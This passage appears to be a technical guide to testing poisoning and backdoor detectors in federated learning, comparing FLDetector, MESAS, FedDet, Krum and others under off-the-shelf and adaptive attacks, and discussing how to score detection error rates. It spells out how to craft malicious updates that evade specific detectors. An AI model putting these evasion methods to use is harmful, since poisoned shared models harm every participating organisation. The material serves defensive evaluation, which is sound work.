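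Published attack code also needs checking, because mistakes in it can make attacks look stronger than they are. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks add the trigger after the image is normalised, although a real attacker would have to add it to the original. The official code for A3FL allowed values from −2 to 2 in poisoned images where only 0 to 1 was possible, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained mistakes in its version of DeepSight, a detector based on clustering, that made DeepSight worse at finding malicious updates.

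### The attacks in order of strength

The weakest attack is random noise, in which a malicious client sends random numbers instead of an update. In a model with a million weights, the noise is almost at right angles to every honest update. A detector that misses it probably has a bug or a badly set threshold, unless the noise is too small to do harm.

In a sign-flipping attack, the client trains honestly and then multiplies its update by −1. The update's length stays the same, so a detector that measures only length cannot detect it. Because FLDetector reacts mainly to the start of the flipping, a tester should start this attack once before detection begins and once after.

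Label flipping, a simple form of data poisoning, usually does modest damage, but it can be harder to detect than much stronger attacks because the update comes from real training. A tester who skips weak attacks may therefore miss a gap in the detector.

The scaling attack plants a backdoor and amplifies the update that carries it. The attacker copies a malicious client's training examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's target label. The client trains on the originals and copies together, then multiplies its update by a fixed factor. In a plain average over 100 equally weighted clients, a factor of 100 cancels the division by 100, so the malicious client's update counts in full.

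Zhang and colleagues multiplied the attackers' updates by 100, which makes them easy to spot. They also tested a simplified version of FLDetector that scored clients only by the length of their updates. On FEMNIST, with the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule, the simplified version found 71% of the attackers and flagged no honest clients. The full detector found all the attackers and flagged 3% of the honest clients. Most of the detection in this test therefore didn't need prediction. A tester should repeat the attack with smaller factors, down to 1, which keeps the poisoned training but removes the enlargement.

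A Little Is Enough (ALIE) tests whether a detector can find attackers whose updates are not outliers. The attackers train the same kind of backdoor, but instead of scaling up their updates, they trim them to stay within a range that robust aggregation rules accept. Suppose honest updates to one weight lie between 0.9 and 1.2, with an average of 1.05, and the backdoor would work best if the weight rose by 3. The attackers control 20 of 100 clients, and each of the 20 sends 1.2. The average becomes 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.08. No update lies outside the honest range, but the attackers have raised the average by 0.03 and can do so again in the next round.

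Rare-input backdoors, also called edge-case attacks, need no trigger. The attacker adds mislabelled examples of a kind that hardly any honest client has, so the honest clients' training does little to correct the mistake. In one experiment in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, the malicious clients labelled pictures of unripe bananas as cucumbers.

Backdoor attacks that use rare inputs can get past a defence that stops fixed triggers. Dao and colleagues ran both kinds against Krum on FEMNIST, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.2% for a fixed trigger and 96.5% for the rare inputs. A tester who had run only the fixed trigger would have concluded that Krum prevents backdoors on this data set.

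The strongest untargeted attacks, such as Stat-Opt and Dyn-Opt, involve an optimisation. Khan and colleagues describe both attacks, which share the general form

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar\Delta + \gamma\, p ,$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean of the honest updates, $p$ is a harmful direction and $\gamma$ is the size of the shift. The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ that a given aggregation rule still accepts. Stat-Opt, which Fang and others published in 2020, uses a fixed recipe for the direction and pushes every weight against the sign of its honest change. Dyn-Opt, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), chooses a direction to suit the data in each round.

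For example, suppose four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the server discards any update more than 0.5 away from the median. The honest mean is 1.05, and the attacker wants to push it down. If the attacker sends a low value, the median of the five updates is 1.0, so the lowest value the server accepts is 0.5. The attacker's update can therefore be at most $\gamma$ = 1.05 − 0.5 = 0.55 below the honest mean.

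### An attack tuned to a different rule is still off-the-shelf

Stat-Opt and Dyn-Opt search for the largest shift that passes a rule, but they are adaptive attacks only if that rule is the detector under test. The attacker in the last example found the shift of 0.55 by studying a rule based on the median. FLDetector doesn't measure distance from the median, so the same shift might be far too large to pass FLDetector, or much smaller than the largest shift that would pass.

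The original test of FLDetector shows how this can mislead a reader. Zhang and colleagues ran the attack of Fang and others on FEMNIST with four aggregation rules: plain averaging, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. With each rule, FLDetector found every attacker and flagged no honest clients. But Fang and others designed their attack to defeat aggregation rules, so the perfect score shows that FLDetector catches attackers who have prepared for the aggregation rule, not how it would fare against attackers who have prepared for FLDetector itself. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and designed separate attacks to test FLDetector against such attackers.

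ALIE is similar because its attackers trim their updates to pass robust aggregation. A paper can therefore report results against several sophisticated attacks without including any adaptive tests. A tester can note beside each attack the rule it was tuned to evade.

### FLDetector against attacks not aimed at it

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, which introduced FLForensics, re-tests FLDetector on five data sets: three familiar image sets, ImageNet-Fruits (photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables) and Sentiment140 (tweets labelled by mood). There were 100 clients, or 40 for ImageNet-Fruits, and 20% of them were malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the malicious ones attacked each time. The scaling attack used a factor of 1, so it did not enlarge the malicious updates.

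The table gives the share of clients that FLDetector classified correctly, with the FPR and FNR in brackets.

| Data set | Scaling, factor 1 | ALIE | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96% (4%, 5%) | 0% (100%, 100%) | 16% (80%, 100%) |
| FashionMNIST | 87% (14%, 10%) | 0% (100%, 100%) | 39% (56%, 80%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% (54%, 85%) | 0% (100%, 100%) | 16% (80%, 100%) |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 48% (44%, 88%) | 8% (91%, 100%) | 75% (28%, 25%) |
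| Sentiment140 | 2% (98%, 100%) | 1% (99%, 100%) | 8% (90%, 100%) |

A server that never flagged anyone would classify 80% of the clients correctly, because 80% are honest. FLDetector did better than that in only two of the 15 cases, both under the scaling attack. On MNIST it missed one attacker and flagged three honest clients.

The zeros under ALIE on three data sets mean that FLDetector passed all 20 attackers and flagged all 80 honest clients. It must have separated the two groups perfectly but labeled the wrong one as malicious. A detector that couldn't tell the groups apart would flag clients at random and get some of them right. If it flagged 30% of all clients, for instance, its FPR would be about 30% and its FNR about 70%. The two rates would add up to about 100% whatever share it flagged, compared with 200% for FLDetector on these data sets.

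FLDetector can remove honest clients and keep the attackers, because it always flags the group with the higher average score without checking which group is larger or which one does harm. Suppose eight honest clients each have a prediction error of 1.0 and two attackers each have an error of 0.2. Dividing each error by the total of 8.4 gives each honest client a score of 0.119 and each attacker 0.024. The scores form two distinct groups, and the server removes the eight honest clients because their average is higher.

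If the server had flagged the smaller group, it would have classified every client correctly in those three tests. But that rule would fail whenever the attackers were in the majority, and it would flag a few unusual hospitals whenever their updates were the hardest to predict. Reversing FLDetector's verdicts would not work either, because FLDetector labelled most clients correctly under the scaling attack on MNIST. A tester should save every client's detection score as well as the verdict, because without the scores they can't tell whether the measurement or the labelling failed.

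A detector that mistakes honest clients for malicious ones, and malicious ones for honest, can be worse than no detector. ALIE reached an ASR of 94% on MNIST under plain averaging but only 1.3% under the median, so the median alone would have stopped it. But if FLDetector first removes all the honest clients, the median is computed only from malicious updates.

### Why the original test came out differently

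Zhang and colleagues reported almost the opposite result. In their tests on FEMNIST, FLDetector found every attacker under ALIE. It flagged 10% of the honest clients when the server used plain averaging and none when it used the three robust rules. With the median as the aggregation rule, FLDetector reduced ALIE's ASR from 100% to 0.3% on MNIST and from 95% to 1.8% on CIFAR-10, two of the data sets from the re-test. The ASR would probably not have fallen this far if the server had kept only the attackers.

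Non-IID data, the re-test's explanation for the difference, cannot be the whole reason. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both papers divided the data among 100 clients using the FCJ split with a bias of 0.5, so the honest clients were equally diverse in both tests. If honest and malicious clients had been hard to tell apart, FLDetector would also have confused them, but it separated them perfectly.

The way the clients trained is a more likely cause, because FLDetector predicts honest updates less accurately when clients take many steps per round. In the re-test, each client went through its data once per round in small batches, which took about 19 steps on MNIST for an average client with 600 images. Attackers who all trim their updates to the same range may send steadier updates than honest clients do.

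ALIE can invert a score, as one of Zhang and colleagues' own results shows. On FEMNIST with plain averaging, their simplified detector, which used only the length of the updates and the same labelling rule, passed every ALIE attacker and flagged 93% of the honest clients. The attackers' trimmed updates were evidently shorter than most honest ones. FLDetector's predictions were accurate enough to correct this in the original test, but may not have been in the re-test.

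The two tests also differed in the share of malicious clients (28% in the original) and in the learning rate, which was ten times higher on CIFAR-10 in the re-test. To find the cause, a tester could run ALIE twice, once with a single gradient step per round and once with a full pass over the data in batches, and keep everything else the same.

Neil Gong of Duke University co-wrote both papers, so the re-test result can't simply be put down to a rival group misunderstanding the method. But FLForensics is more useful if detectors fail during training, so Gong and his co-authors had a reason to emphasise such failures. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using FLDetector in a federation that trains with FedAvg.

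### Six detectors under the same backdoors

Dao and colleagues ran published backdoor attacks against six detectors on CIFAR-10, again selecting 10 of 100 clients at random per round, with 10% of all clients malicious. Dao and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious updates that the detector flags (the same as 1 minus the FNR). They counted only rounds with at least one attacker. These are the results for a backdoor with a fixed trigger:

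| Detector | Precision | Recall | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | – | – | 58% |
| FLAME | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| DeepSight | 7% | 10% | 68% |
| RFLBAT | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| m-Krum | 83% | 83% | 12% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11% | 67% | 82% |
| FLDetector | 40% | 20% | 52% |

Rounds with at least one attacker have 1.5 attackers among the ten clients on average, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator all had lower precision than this. Most of the updates they removed were honest, and the ASR was higher with each of them than with no defence. The attackers had only poisoned about a third of each training batch and left their updates at their natural size, without trying to evade any of the detectors.

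A low ASR does not always mean that a detector found the attackers. Rejecting every client's update would also keep backdoors out, but the model would then learn nothing from the clients. Against DBA, in which each malicious client plants a piece of the trigger, BackdoorIndicator had a recall of 100% and the ASR was only 2%. But its precision was 14%, about the same as if it had flagged every client in the round.

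m-Krum looks like the clear winner, but it had help. Dao and colleagues told it how many of the updates in each round were malicious, and it flagged exactly that many, which is why its precision and recall are equal. A real server doesn't have this information. With random selection the number changes from round to round, so even a good estimate of the overall share would often be wrong.

FLDetector had 40% precision and 20% recall against each of the five attacks in the study, although the attacks differ greatly. This suggests that its verdicts did not depend on the attack. The setting may explain this, because a selected client had only a 10% chance of having sent an update in the previous round, which FLDetector needs. The test shows that FLDetector doesn't suit this kind of federation, but it gives little evidence of how well the method recognises these backdoors when all clients join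 every round.

### How many papers use only simple attacks

The survey by Khan and colleagues suggests that many researchers test only the weaker attacks in this range. They write that about 40% of the 50 papers "opt for simplistic approaches", such as random noise, label flipping, sign flipping and bit flipping (inverting bits in the numbers a client sends). Earlier work had shown that these attacks do little damage even under conditions that favour the attacker.

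The survey's wording leaves open whether these papers used only simple attacks, and its list of the attacks in each paper doesn't settle the question. About a quarter of the papers are listed with only noise, flips and similarly crude changes, and about two thirds with at least one attack of this kind. Neither count matches the 40%, and Khan and colleagues don't explain how they classified the papers. It is safer to read the figure as the share of papers that relied mainly on simple attacks than as the share that used only those.

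The 40% figure does not measure how many papers lack an adaptive test, because the survey's list has no column for adaptive attacks. The list is also incomplete. For FLDetector, it includes only Stat-Opt, although Zhang and colleagues ran four published attacks and others designed for FLDetector. A paper in the 40% might therefore contain an adaptive test that the survey did not record. A paper in the other 60% might have used ALIE and Dyn-Opt without aiming an attack at its own detector, so the share without an adaptive test could be well above 40%.

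## Designing and running an adaptive attack on the detector

An off-the-shelf attack passes a detector only if its updates happen to look benign. An adaptive attacker treats the detector as a limit on what a malicious client may send, and searches for the most harmful update within that limit:

$$H^* = \max_{\Delta_{\text{mal}}} \; \text{harm}(\Delta_{\text{mal}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\Delta_{\text{mal}}) \le \tau .$$

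Here $s$ is the detection score and $\tau$ is the highest score the detector accepts as benign. Harm means lost accuracy in an untargeted attack and the ASR in a backdoor attack.

Anyone who claims a detector works is in effect claiming that $H^*$ is small. Testers cannot measure $H^*$ directly because they cannot try every possible update. If an attack passes the detector and lowers the global model's accuracy by ten points, $H^*$ is at least ten points. If the attack does no damage, $H^*$ may be zero, or the testers may have missed a better attack.

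### From the detection score to a constraint

The constraint on the attacker depends on how the detector uses its scores to decide which clients pass. FLTrust gives weight to any update whose cosine similarity to the server's own update is above zero, so the attacker needs a positive cosine. The autoencoder of Li and colleagues passes every client whose reconstruction error is no higher than the mean for the round, so the limit depends on what the other clients send. When FLDetector finds more than one group of clients, it passes the group with the lower average score. A malicious client therefore needs a prediction error similar to the honest clients' errors, which may be far from zero.

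Some rules constrain the attackers as a group. MESAS, the detector with six statistics, compares the values above each statistic's median with the values below it. Suppose five honest clients have Euclidean distances of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and two attackers both have a distance of 2.3. The median is 1.4, and the average difference from it is 0.63 for the values above and 0.2 for the values below. If one attacker instead has a distance of 0.3, the median is 1.3, and the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on both sides, so the comparison detects no difference. Neither attacker is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

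The attacker at 0.3 sends a tiny update that does little harm itself but helps the other attacker avoid detection. The pair would also have to make this work on the other statistics and in every layer. Still, a tester who tries to make every malicious client look ordinary may be solving a harder problem than evading the detector requires.

The tester has to freeze the detector before tuning the attack. Suppose a detector flags scores above 0.5, and the tester finds a harmful update that scores 0.49. The designers then lower the threshold to 0.4, catch the attack and report an FNR of zero. A real attacker would respond with an update that scores 0.39. The lower threshold also flags more honest clients, so an FPR measured at 0.5 no longer applies. The designers can still change the detector, but the tester must then tune a new attack and measure both error rates again.

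The tester freezes the detector's code, the round in which detection starts, and the aggregation rule that follows detection. The code must be frozen because published versions of Krum and FLAME differ. If a detector recomputes its threshold each round, the tester freezes the formula. Krauß and Dmitrienko concede that the significance levels in MESAS seemed to depend on how the data was distributed, and that a new task may need new values. The tester should choose settings like these on attack-free rounds, before the attack begins.

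### How much room a single score leaves

Yang, Gu and He, in *A Robust and Efficient Federated Learning Algorithm against Adaptive Model Poisoning Attacks*, write four published untargeted attacks as optimisation problems:

| Attack | What the attacker maximises | Limit on the malicious updates |
|---|---|---|
| Stat-Opt | Shift of the global model against the direction of honest training | Whatever the aggregation rule lets through |
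| Dyn-Opt | Distance between the poisoned and the clean global model | The same, with all malicious updates shifted along one chosen direction |
| Min-Max | Distance from the honest updates | No further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other |
| Min-Sum | Sum of squared distances from the honest updates | No more than the largest such sum for an honest update |

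Min-Max and Min-Sum attackers don't need to know the server's aggregation rule. They assume that any distance-based detector will accept a malicious update that is no farther from the honest updates than those are from each other. This makes both attacks close to adaptive against a rule like Krum, but not against FLDetector, which checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its past ones.

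Yang and colleagues give two reasons why such attacks get through: models have very many weights, and honest clients hold different data. A rough calculation shows how both matter. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of $d$ weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two honest updates are then about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. An update shifted by $r$ from the honest average is about $\sqrt{r^2 + d\sigma^2}$ away from each honest one. The Min-Max limit therefore allows

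$$r^2 + d\sigma^2 \le 2d\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \le \sigma\sqrt{d} .$$

For a model with a million weights, the attacker can shift the update by $1000\,\sigma$ and put the whole shift into one weight. No honest client would come near that value, yet the total distance looks ordinary. More diverse clients have a larger $\sigma$, which lets the attacker shift the update further. The exact figure means little because real weights do not vary independently, but it shows why a single distance over the whole model is a loose constraint. A detector that also checks the largest change in any weight, as MESAS does, would catch this particular update.

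Yang and colleagues conclude that a defender should aim to reduce the attacker's objective, so a defence that catches nobody is still good if attackers can do little harm within its limits. Their method, FedDet, flags no clients. It splits each model into layers, rescales every client's layer to the median length for that layer and averages the results.

The FedDet paper derives upper limits on how far an attacker can push a malicious update, and argues that FedDet is more robust than Krum because its limit is lower. This doesn't follow, since Krum's higher limit may only mean that its proof was less precise. The proofs for FedDet also appear to assume that malicious updates meet a condition meant for honest training, which an attacker has no reason to respect. The experiments are better evidence that FedDet is more robust than Krum. With 24 clients on FEMNIST, 20% of them malicious, the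 global model had 41% accuracy under the Dyn-Opt attack with FedDet and 30% with Krum. But m-Krum did better than FedDet at the same share of malicious clients.

### An attack built to match FLDetector's predictions

Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector by working backwards from its score. FLDetector predicts each client's update $\hat g$ from the client's previous update and the movement of the global model, then measures the distance to what the client sends. The malicious client sends the prediction plus a perturbation:

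$$g_{\text{mal}} = \hat g + P, \qquad \lVert P \rVert = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \lVert \hat g_k - g_k \rVert .$$

The length of $P$ is the average prediction error over the clients, so the malicious client's error equals that average. The direction of $P$ comes from Dyn-Opt.

An attacker who receives every global model can compute the server's predictions for the malicious clients. The server estimates curvature from past global models and aggregated updates. If the attacker knows the learning rate, it can calculate each aggregated update from the difference between two consecutive global models. It also knows what its own clients sent last time. The attacker only has to estimate the honest clients' prediction errors, which it can do by training a few of its own clients honestly.

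This constraint still allows a client to drift far from honest updates, because FLDetector compares a client only with its own past. Ignoring the curvature term for simplicity, suppose the honest update to a weight stays near 5.0 and the average prediction error is 0.2. A malicious client that starts at 5.0 and lowers its update by 0.2 each round reaches zero after 25 rounds and −5.0 after 50. By then it is sending the reverse of an honest update, but its prediction error has never been above average. The formula allows this drift, though Khan and colleagues do not report whether it happened in their experiments.

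They ran the attack on four data sets, with both training algorithms and four shares of malicious clients. Each cell gives the FPR and then the FNR:

| Malicious clients | Algorithm | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FedSGD | 40% / 100% | 52% / 40% | 21% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| 5% | FedAvg | 2% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 13% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| 10% | FedSGD | 39% / 100% | 56% / 60% | 37% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
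| 10% | FedAvg | 2% / 100% | 2% / 100% | 23% / 67% | 0% / 100% |
| 15% | FedSGD | 48% / 80% | 54% / 30% | 35% / 35% | 0% / 100% |
| 15% | FedAvg | 2% / 100% | 5% / 100% | 18% / 67% | 0% / 100% |
| 20% | FedSGD | 45% / 100% | 62% / 30% | 35% / 33% | 0% / 100% |
| 20% | FedAvg | 1% / 100% | 6% / 100% | 17% / 67% | 0% / 100% |

With FedAvg, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST and FashionMNIST at every share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and 20% malicious clients, it missed 67% of the attackers and flagged 17% of the honest clients. These two rates add up to 84%, only slightly better than the 100% expected from flagging clients at random. On MNIST with FedSGD, they add up to between 128% and 145%, which is worse than random flagging.

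The attack worked least well on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, where FLDetector caught every attacker when attackers made up 5% or 10% of clients. Khan and colleagues write that the false negative rate is above zero in every case except one, but their table has two zeros. This error makes little difference to the overall result.

The 67% figure on CIFAR-10 is also odd because that experiment had 100 clients, and no whole number of attackers out of 10 or 20 gives 67%. The figure is probably an average over several runs. FLDetector could have missed every attacker in two runs and caught every attacker in a third, or it could have missed some attackers in each run. An operator would want to know which happened, because a detector that sometimes fails completely poses a different risk from one that always misses two thirds of attackers.

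### How much of this is due to adaptation

The FEMNIST column provides no evidence about the adaptive attack. FLDetector had already missed every malicious client there in the milder test with noisy data, so the FNR could not rise. Zhang and colleagues had reported an FNR of zero on FEMNIST against four published attacks. Differences in the training setup or the implementation may explain the gap. To find out, a tester could first run a crude attack that FLDetector ought to catch, such as updates enlarged a hundredfold. If FLDetector still flags nobody, it isn't working in this setup, and an adaptive attack can't test it.

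The results on MNIST and FashionMNIST are much better evidence. FLDetector made no errors on either dataset in the test with noisy data, whichever training algorithm the clients used, but it found no attackers under the adaptive attack with FedAvg.

The study has no such baseline for CIFAR-10, but FLDetector missed 85% of attackers on that dataset when FLForensics re-tested it with an off-the-shelf scaling attack. Adaptation may therefore explain little of the 67% FNR with FedAvg.

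The table reports only evasion, and Khan and colleagues give no accuracy for the global model under this attack. A high FNR is a success for the attacker only if the updates do harm, because an honest client evades the detector too. On MNIST in particular, the updates may do very little harm, since even Stat-Opt did hardly any damage there under FedAvg.

Khan and colleagues show that missed attackers can make a later repair of the model less accurate. They ran FedRecover, which reconstructs a poisoned global model, on FEMNIST with some malicious clients left in and some honest ones removed. When both error rates were 30%, the repaired model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack. But they chose those error rates in advance. The adaptive attack on FEMNIST had produced an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%, so this experiment does not measure the damage from that attack.

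### The designers' own attack on FLDetector

The original paper on FLDetector contains an adaptive test that does measure harm. Zhang and colleagues let each malicious client minimise

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\lambda)\, \lVert g - \hat g \rVert ,$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss of an existing attack and the second term penalises any distance from the prediction. A small $\lambda$ favours hiding over harm. They report results for an adapted scaling attack on CIFAR-10, with 28 of 100 clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule. As $\lambda$ fell, FLDetector classified fewer clients correctly, but the ASR stayed low. They conclude that the malicious updates lose their effect when they try to evade detection.

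That may be true of this attack, but a stronger one was available. The scaling attack normally relies on enlarged updates, so it is poorly suited to staying close to a predicted update. ALIE, which trims its updates, reached an ASR of 95% in the same setting without FLDetector. FLDetector also missed two of the 28 attackers using unadapted ALIE. The adaptive attacker also estimated the curvature from its own data, although it could have reconstructed the server's estimate from the global models.

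The penalty is a further weakness, because it may never lead the attacker to the best point within the limit. Suppose an update's harm and its prediction error both equal the size of its shift, $\gamma$, and the detector accepts errors up to 0.5. The attacker then maximises

$$\lambda\gamma - (1-\lambda)\gamma = (2\lambda - 1)\,\gamma .$$

If $\lambda$ is below one half, the best shift is zero and the attack is harmless; above one half, the best shift is as large as possible and the detector catches it. No value of $\lambda$ makes 0.5 the single best shift, though an attacker with a hard limit would choose it. Real loss functions are curved, so a penalty can produce an intermediate shift, but a tester who sees the attack jump from harmless to detected should try a hard limit before concluding that the detector works.

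The two tests of FLDetector are compatible. Khan and colleagues showed that their attack evades detection but did not measure its harm, while Zhang and colleagues found little harm from an attack that was probably too weak. Neither test shows $H^*$, how much damage an attacker can do while remaining undetected. A tester could learn more by running Khan and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 and recording the FNR and the global model's accuracy in the same run.

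### Six statistics against an attacker who knows them

MESAS relies on its six statistics conflicting with one another, so that matching them all leaves no room for harm. To test this, Krauß and Dmitrienko gave the attacker full knowledge of the server's code and let it train against several objectives at once:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,(\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2 + \dots) .$$

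$L_{\text{task}}$ covers accuracy on ordinary inputs and on the backdoor. Each $L_j$ measures how far one statistic is from the attacker's target value, which the attacker finds by first training a clean model. The factors $\lambda_j$ bring all the losses to the same scale. Without them, a statistic with a loss of 0.0001 would have almost no influence next to a main loss of 10. The attacker could also rescale its updates or copy whole layers from the clean model.

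This attacker defeated other defences, including FoolsGold, an older method that compares the last layers of the clients' updates. With 20 clients, nine of them malicious, FoolsGold kept the ASR at 2% when the attackers only poisoned 30% of their data. When they also took the last layer from a clean model, the ASR rose to 64%, the same as under plain averaging. MESAS kept the ASR at 2% against the same attack.

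Against MESAS, the attackers matched four of the six statistics. These were the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance, and the largest and smallest changes in any weight. MESAS still detected their models from the other two, the variance of the weights and the number of weights that increased. In a few experiments the attackers matched the variance too, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. They never matched all six. Krauß and Dmitrienko also tried other ways to balance the objectives, including a published method for finding the best trade-offs, which produced models that no longer worked.

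This is evidence that MESAS is harder to evade than a detector with one score, but it does not rule out harmful attacks that evade detection. Krauß and Dmitrienko argue that MESAS is robust because their attack is stronger than earlier adaptive attacks, but it may still be too weak to establish robustness. They acknowledge that someone may find a better way to match several statistics at once, and suggest that MESAS could then add another statistic.

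We also can't tell from the number of constraints whether a harmful update can satisfy them all. Suppose a model has 20 layers. Six statistics for each layer and six for the complete model make 126 numbers, while the image classifier in these experiments has about 11 million weights. A huge number of different updates share the same 126 numbers, and honest clients with different data already produce some of these updates. Whether any of the updates is also harmful depends on the model and the task, and Krauß and Dmitrienko don't prove that none is.

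The argument for MESAS's count of rising weights is that it has no gradient for an attacker to train against. This makes one way of searching for an attack harder, but it doesn't show that no attack exists. Defences against adversarial examples have relied on the same obstacle, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* shows that such defences can be broken. An attacker can replace the count with a smooth approximation during training, or use a search that needs no gradients. A convincing test of MESAS would include both methods.

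The tests also made detection easier by giving all clients IID data in the default setting. A tester should repeat the adaptive attack with clients whose data are not IID.

The claim that a malicious model cannot pass checks on many statistics and still do harm therefore remains unproven, but it has survived one serious attempt to refute it, which is more evidence than most detectors have.

### Checking that the attack was strong enough

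A failed adaptive attack may only be a weak one, as it was for the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke. Khan and colleagues also draw on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which describes many pitfalls in testing defences against adversarial examples. The same reasoning gives a tester in federated learning several ways to recognise a weak attack:

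- Loosen the constraint step by step. The harm should grow, and with no constraint at all it should match the best attack on an undefended server. If the attack stays harmless when anything is allowed, the detector isn't what stopped it.
- Compare different numbers of attackers. An attacker with more clients can let the extra ones behave honestly, so its best attack can't be weaker than before.
- Look at where the malicious scores lie. If they are well inside the accepted range, the attacker has given up harm for nothing. In the attack on FLDetector by Khan and colleagues, the malicious clients had average prediction errors, although some honest clients must have had larger ones.
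- Include every off-the-shelf attack as a starting point. If ALIE passes the detector and does more damage than the adaptive attack, the search was poor.
- Start the search from several different points and let it run longer. If the result keeps improving, it has not yet reached its limit.
- Weaken the detector on purpose. If the attackers can match four of MESAS's statistics, for instance, they should succeed against a version that uses only those four. If they fail there too, the fault lies in the attack.
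- Replace any step that blocks gradients, such as a count or a hard cut-off, and see whether the attack improves.

The check on the number of attackers reveals a problem in the tests of FedDet. Yang and colleagues report 60.4% accuracy without an attack. Under a version of Stat-Opt tailored to FedDet, accuracy fell to 54.0% when 5% of clients were malicious, but only to 59.6% at 12.5% and 57.1% at 20%. One attacker among about 24 clients did far more damage than three. Three attackers could have matched one by having two train honestly, so the attack with three was not the best available. Yang and colleagues averaged five runs for each setting, so chance is a less likely explanation. They mention that finding a good starting point for this attack is cumbersome and that a bad one may weaken it.

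If an attack fails any check, the tester should improve it before drawing any conclusion about the detector. Even if it passes them all, a stronger attack may exist.

### The objection that attackers know too much

Designers sometimes object that no real attacker has full knowledge of the system. This is a reasonable objection mainly to assuming that the attacker knows the honest updates in the current round, since an attacker can easily learn which detector is in use.

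A practical approach is to run the attack both with and without that knowledge, as Yang and colleagues did for Dyn-Opt against FedDet. In the weaker version, the attackers could use only information they had stored themselves.

| Data set | Malicious clients | Accuracy, honest updates known | Accuracy, honest updates unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 12.5% | 52% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 15% | 30% |

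The attack was considerably weaker on both data sets when the attacker did not know the honest clients' updates. It still did damage on CIFAR-10, since the model's accuracy without any attack was presumably at least the 37% it reached under the fully informed attack with only 12.5% of clients malicious. Yang and colleagues say in one passage that the weaker attacker also did not know the aggregation rule, so the difference between the two attacks may overstate how much knowing the honest updates helps on its own.

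An attacker who cannot see the honest clients' updates is less effective, but how much less depends on the detector. Against FLDetector the difference may be small, because an attacker who joins every round can reconstruct the server's predictions and use its own clients to estimate the honest clients' prediction errors. Against Krum it may be larger, because an update's score depends directly on its distance from other clients' updates in that round.

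A designer may also keep part of the detector secret, for example by drawing the threshold at random in each round. The tester can accept this if the designer states exactly what is secret, and can then give the attacker everything else. The attacker may learn about the secret part by watching which of its clients the server removes, so the test should let it do this and count the removed clients as losses to the attacker.

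## Scoring detection, damage and cost

After a test run, the tester uses the list of flagged clients to score how well the detector told attackers from honest clients, and the trained global model to measure how much harm the attack did. A good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other, so the tester has to score both. The tester also has to measure the overhead the detector adds.

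### Detection accuracy and the two error rates

Detection accuracy is the share of clients that the detector labels correctly. If $p$ is the share of clients that are malicious, then

$$\text{detection accuracy} = p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,(1-\text{FPR}) .$$

A detector that flags nobody has an accuracy of 80% when 20% of clients are attackers, and 99% when 1% are. Accuracy therefore means little unless the reader compares it with $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of clients that are attackers. Some published results are below $1-p$. For example, FLForensics scored 70% in the test described earlier where it caught none of the 20 attackers.

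Two detectors can also have the same accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports two accuracies of 92%, both with 80 honest clients and 20 attackers. In one case, FLForensics missed seven attackers and flagged one honest client. In the other, a simplified version that used only the misclassified input caught every attacker but flagged eight honest clients. The FPR and FNR show this difference.

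Both rates depend on whether the tester counts verdicts per round or over the whole training. Suppose a detector flags a random 5% of honest clients in each round. After 100 rounds, it has flagged more than 99% of them at least once, so a server that permanently removes flagged clients would have almost no honest clients left. An attacker with a 90% chance of passing each round has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 rounds in a row. Real errors are not independent between rounds, so a tester can't calculate the whole-training rates from the per-round rates this way and should measure both.

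A perfect score in a small test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a detector flags none of 80 honest clients and misses none of 20 attackers, its true FPR could still be as high as 3.7% and its true FNR as high as 14% (each at 95% confidence, treating the clients as independent).

### The same error rates in a larger federation

Suppose a detector has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%. Its verdicts are quite reliable in a small federation with many attackers, but not in a large one with few:

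| | 100 clients, 20 malicious | 10,000 clients, 100 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers caught | 18 | 90 |
| Attackers missed | 2 | 10 |
| Honest clients removed | 4 | 495 |
| Precision (share of flagged clients that are malicious) | 82% | 15% |
| Detection accuracy | 94% | 95% |

In the larger federation, about 85% of the clients that the server removes are honest. Only the precision shows this problem, because the error rates are the same in both columns and detection accuracy rises slightly.

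The FPR would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the flagged clients in the larger federation to be malicious. A test with 80 honest clients cannot measure a rate that low, since a single false alarm makes the FPR 1.25%. Testing a detector for use with thousands of clients therefore requires far more honest clients than most papers use, though it does not need many attackers.

### Attack success and accuracy on the main task

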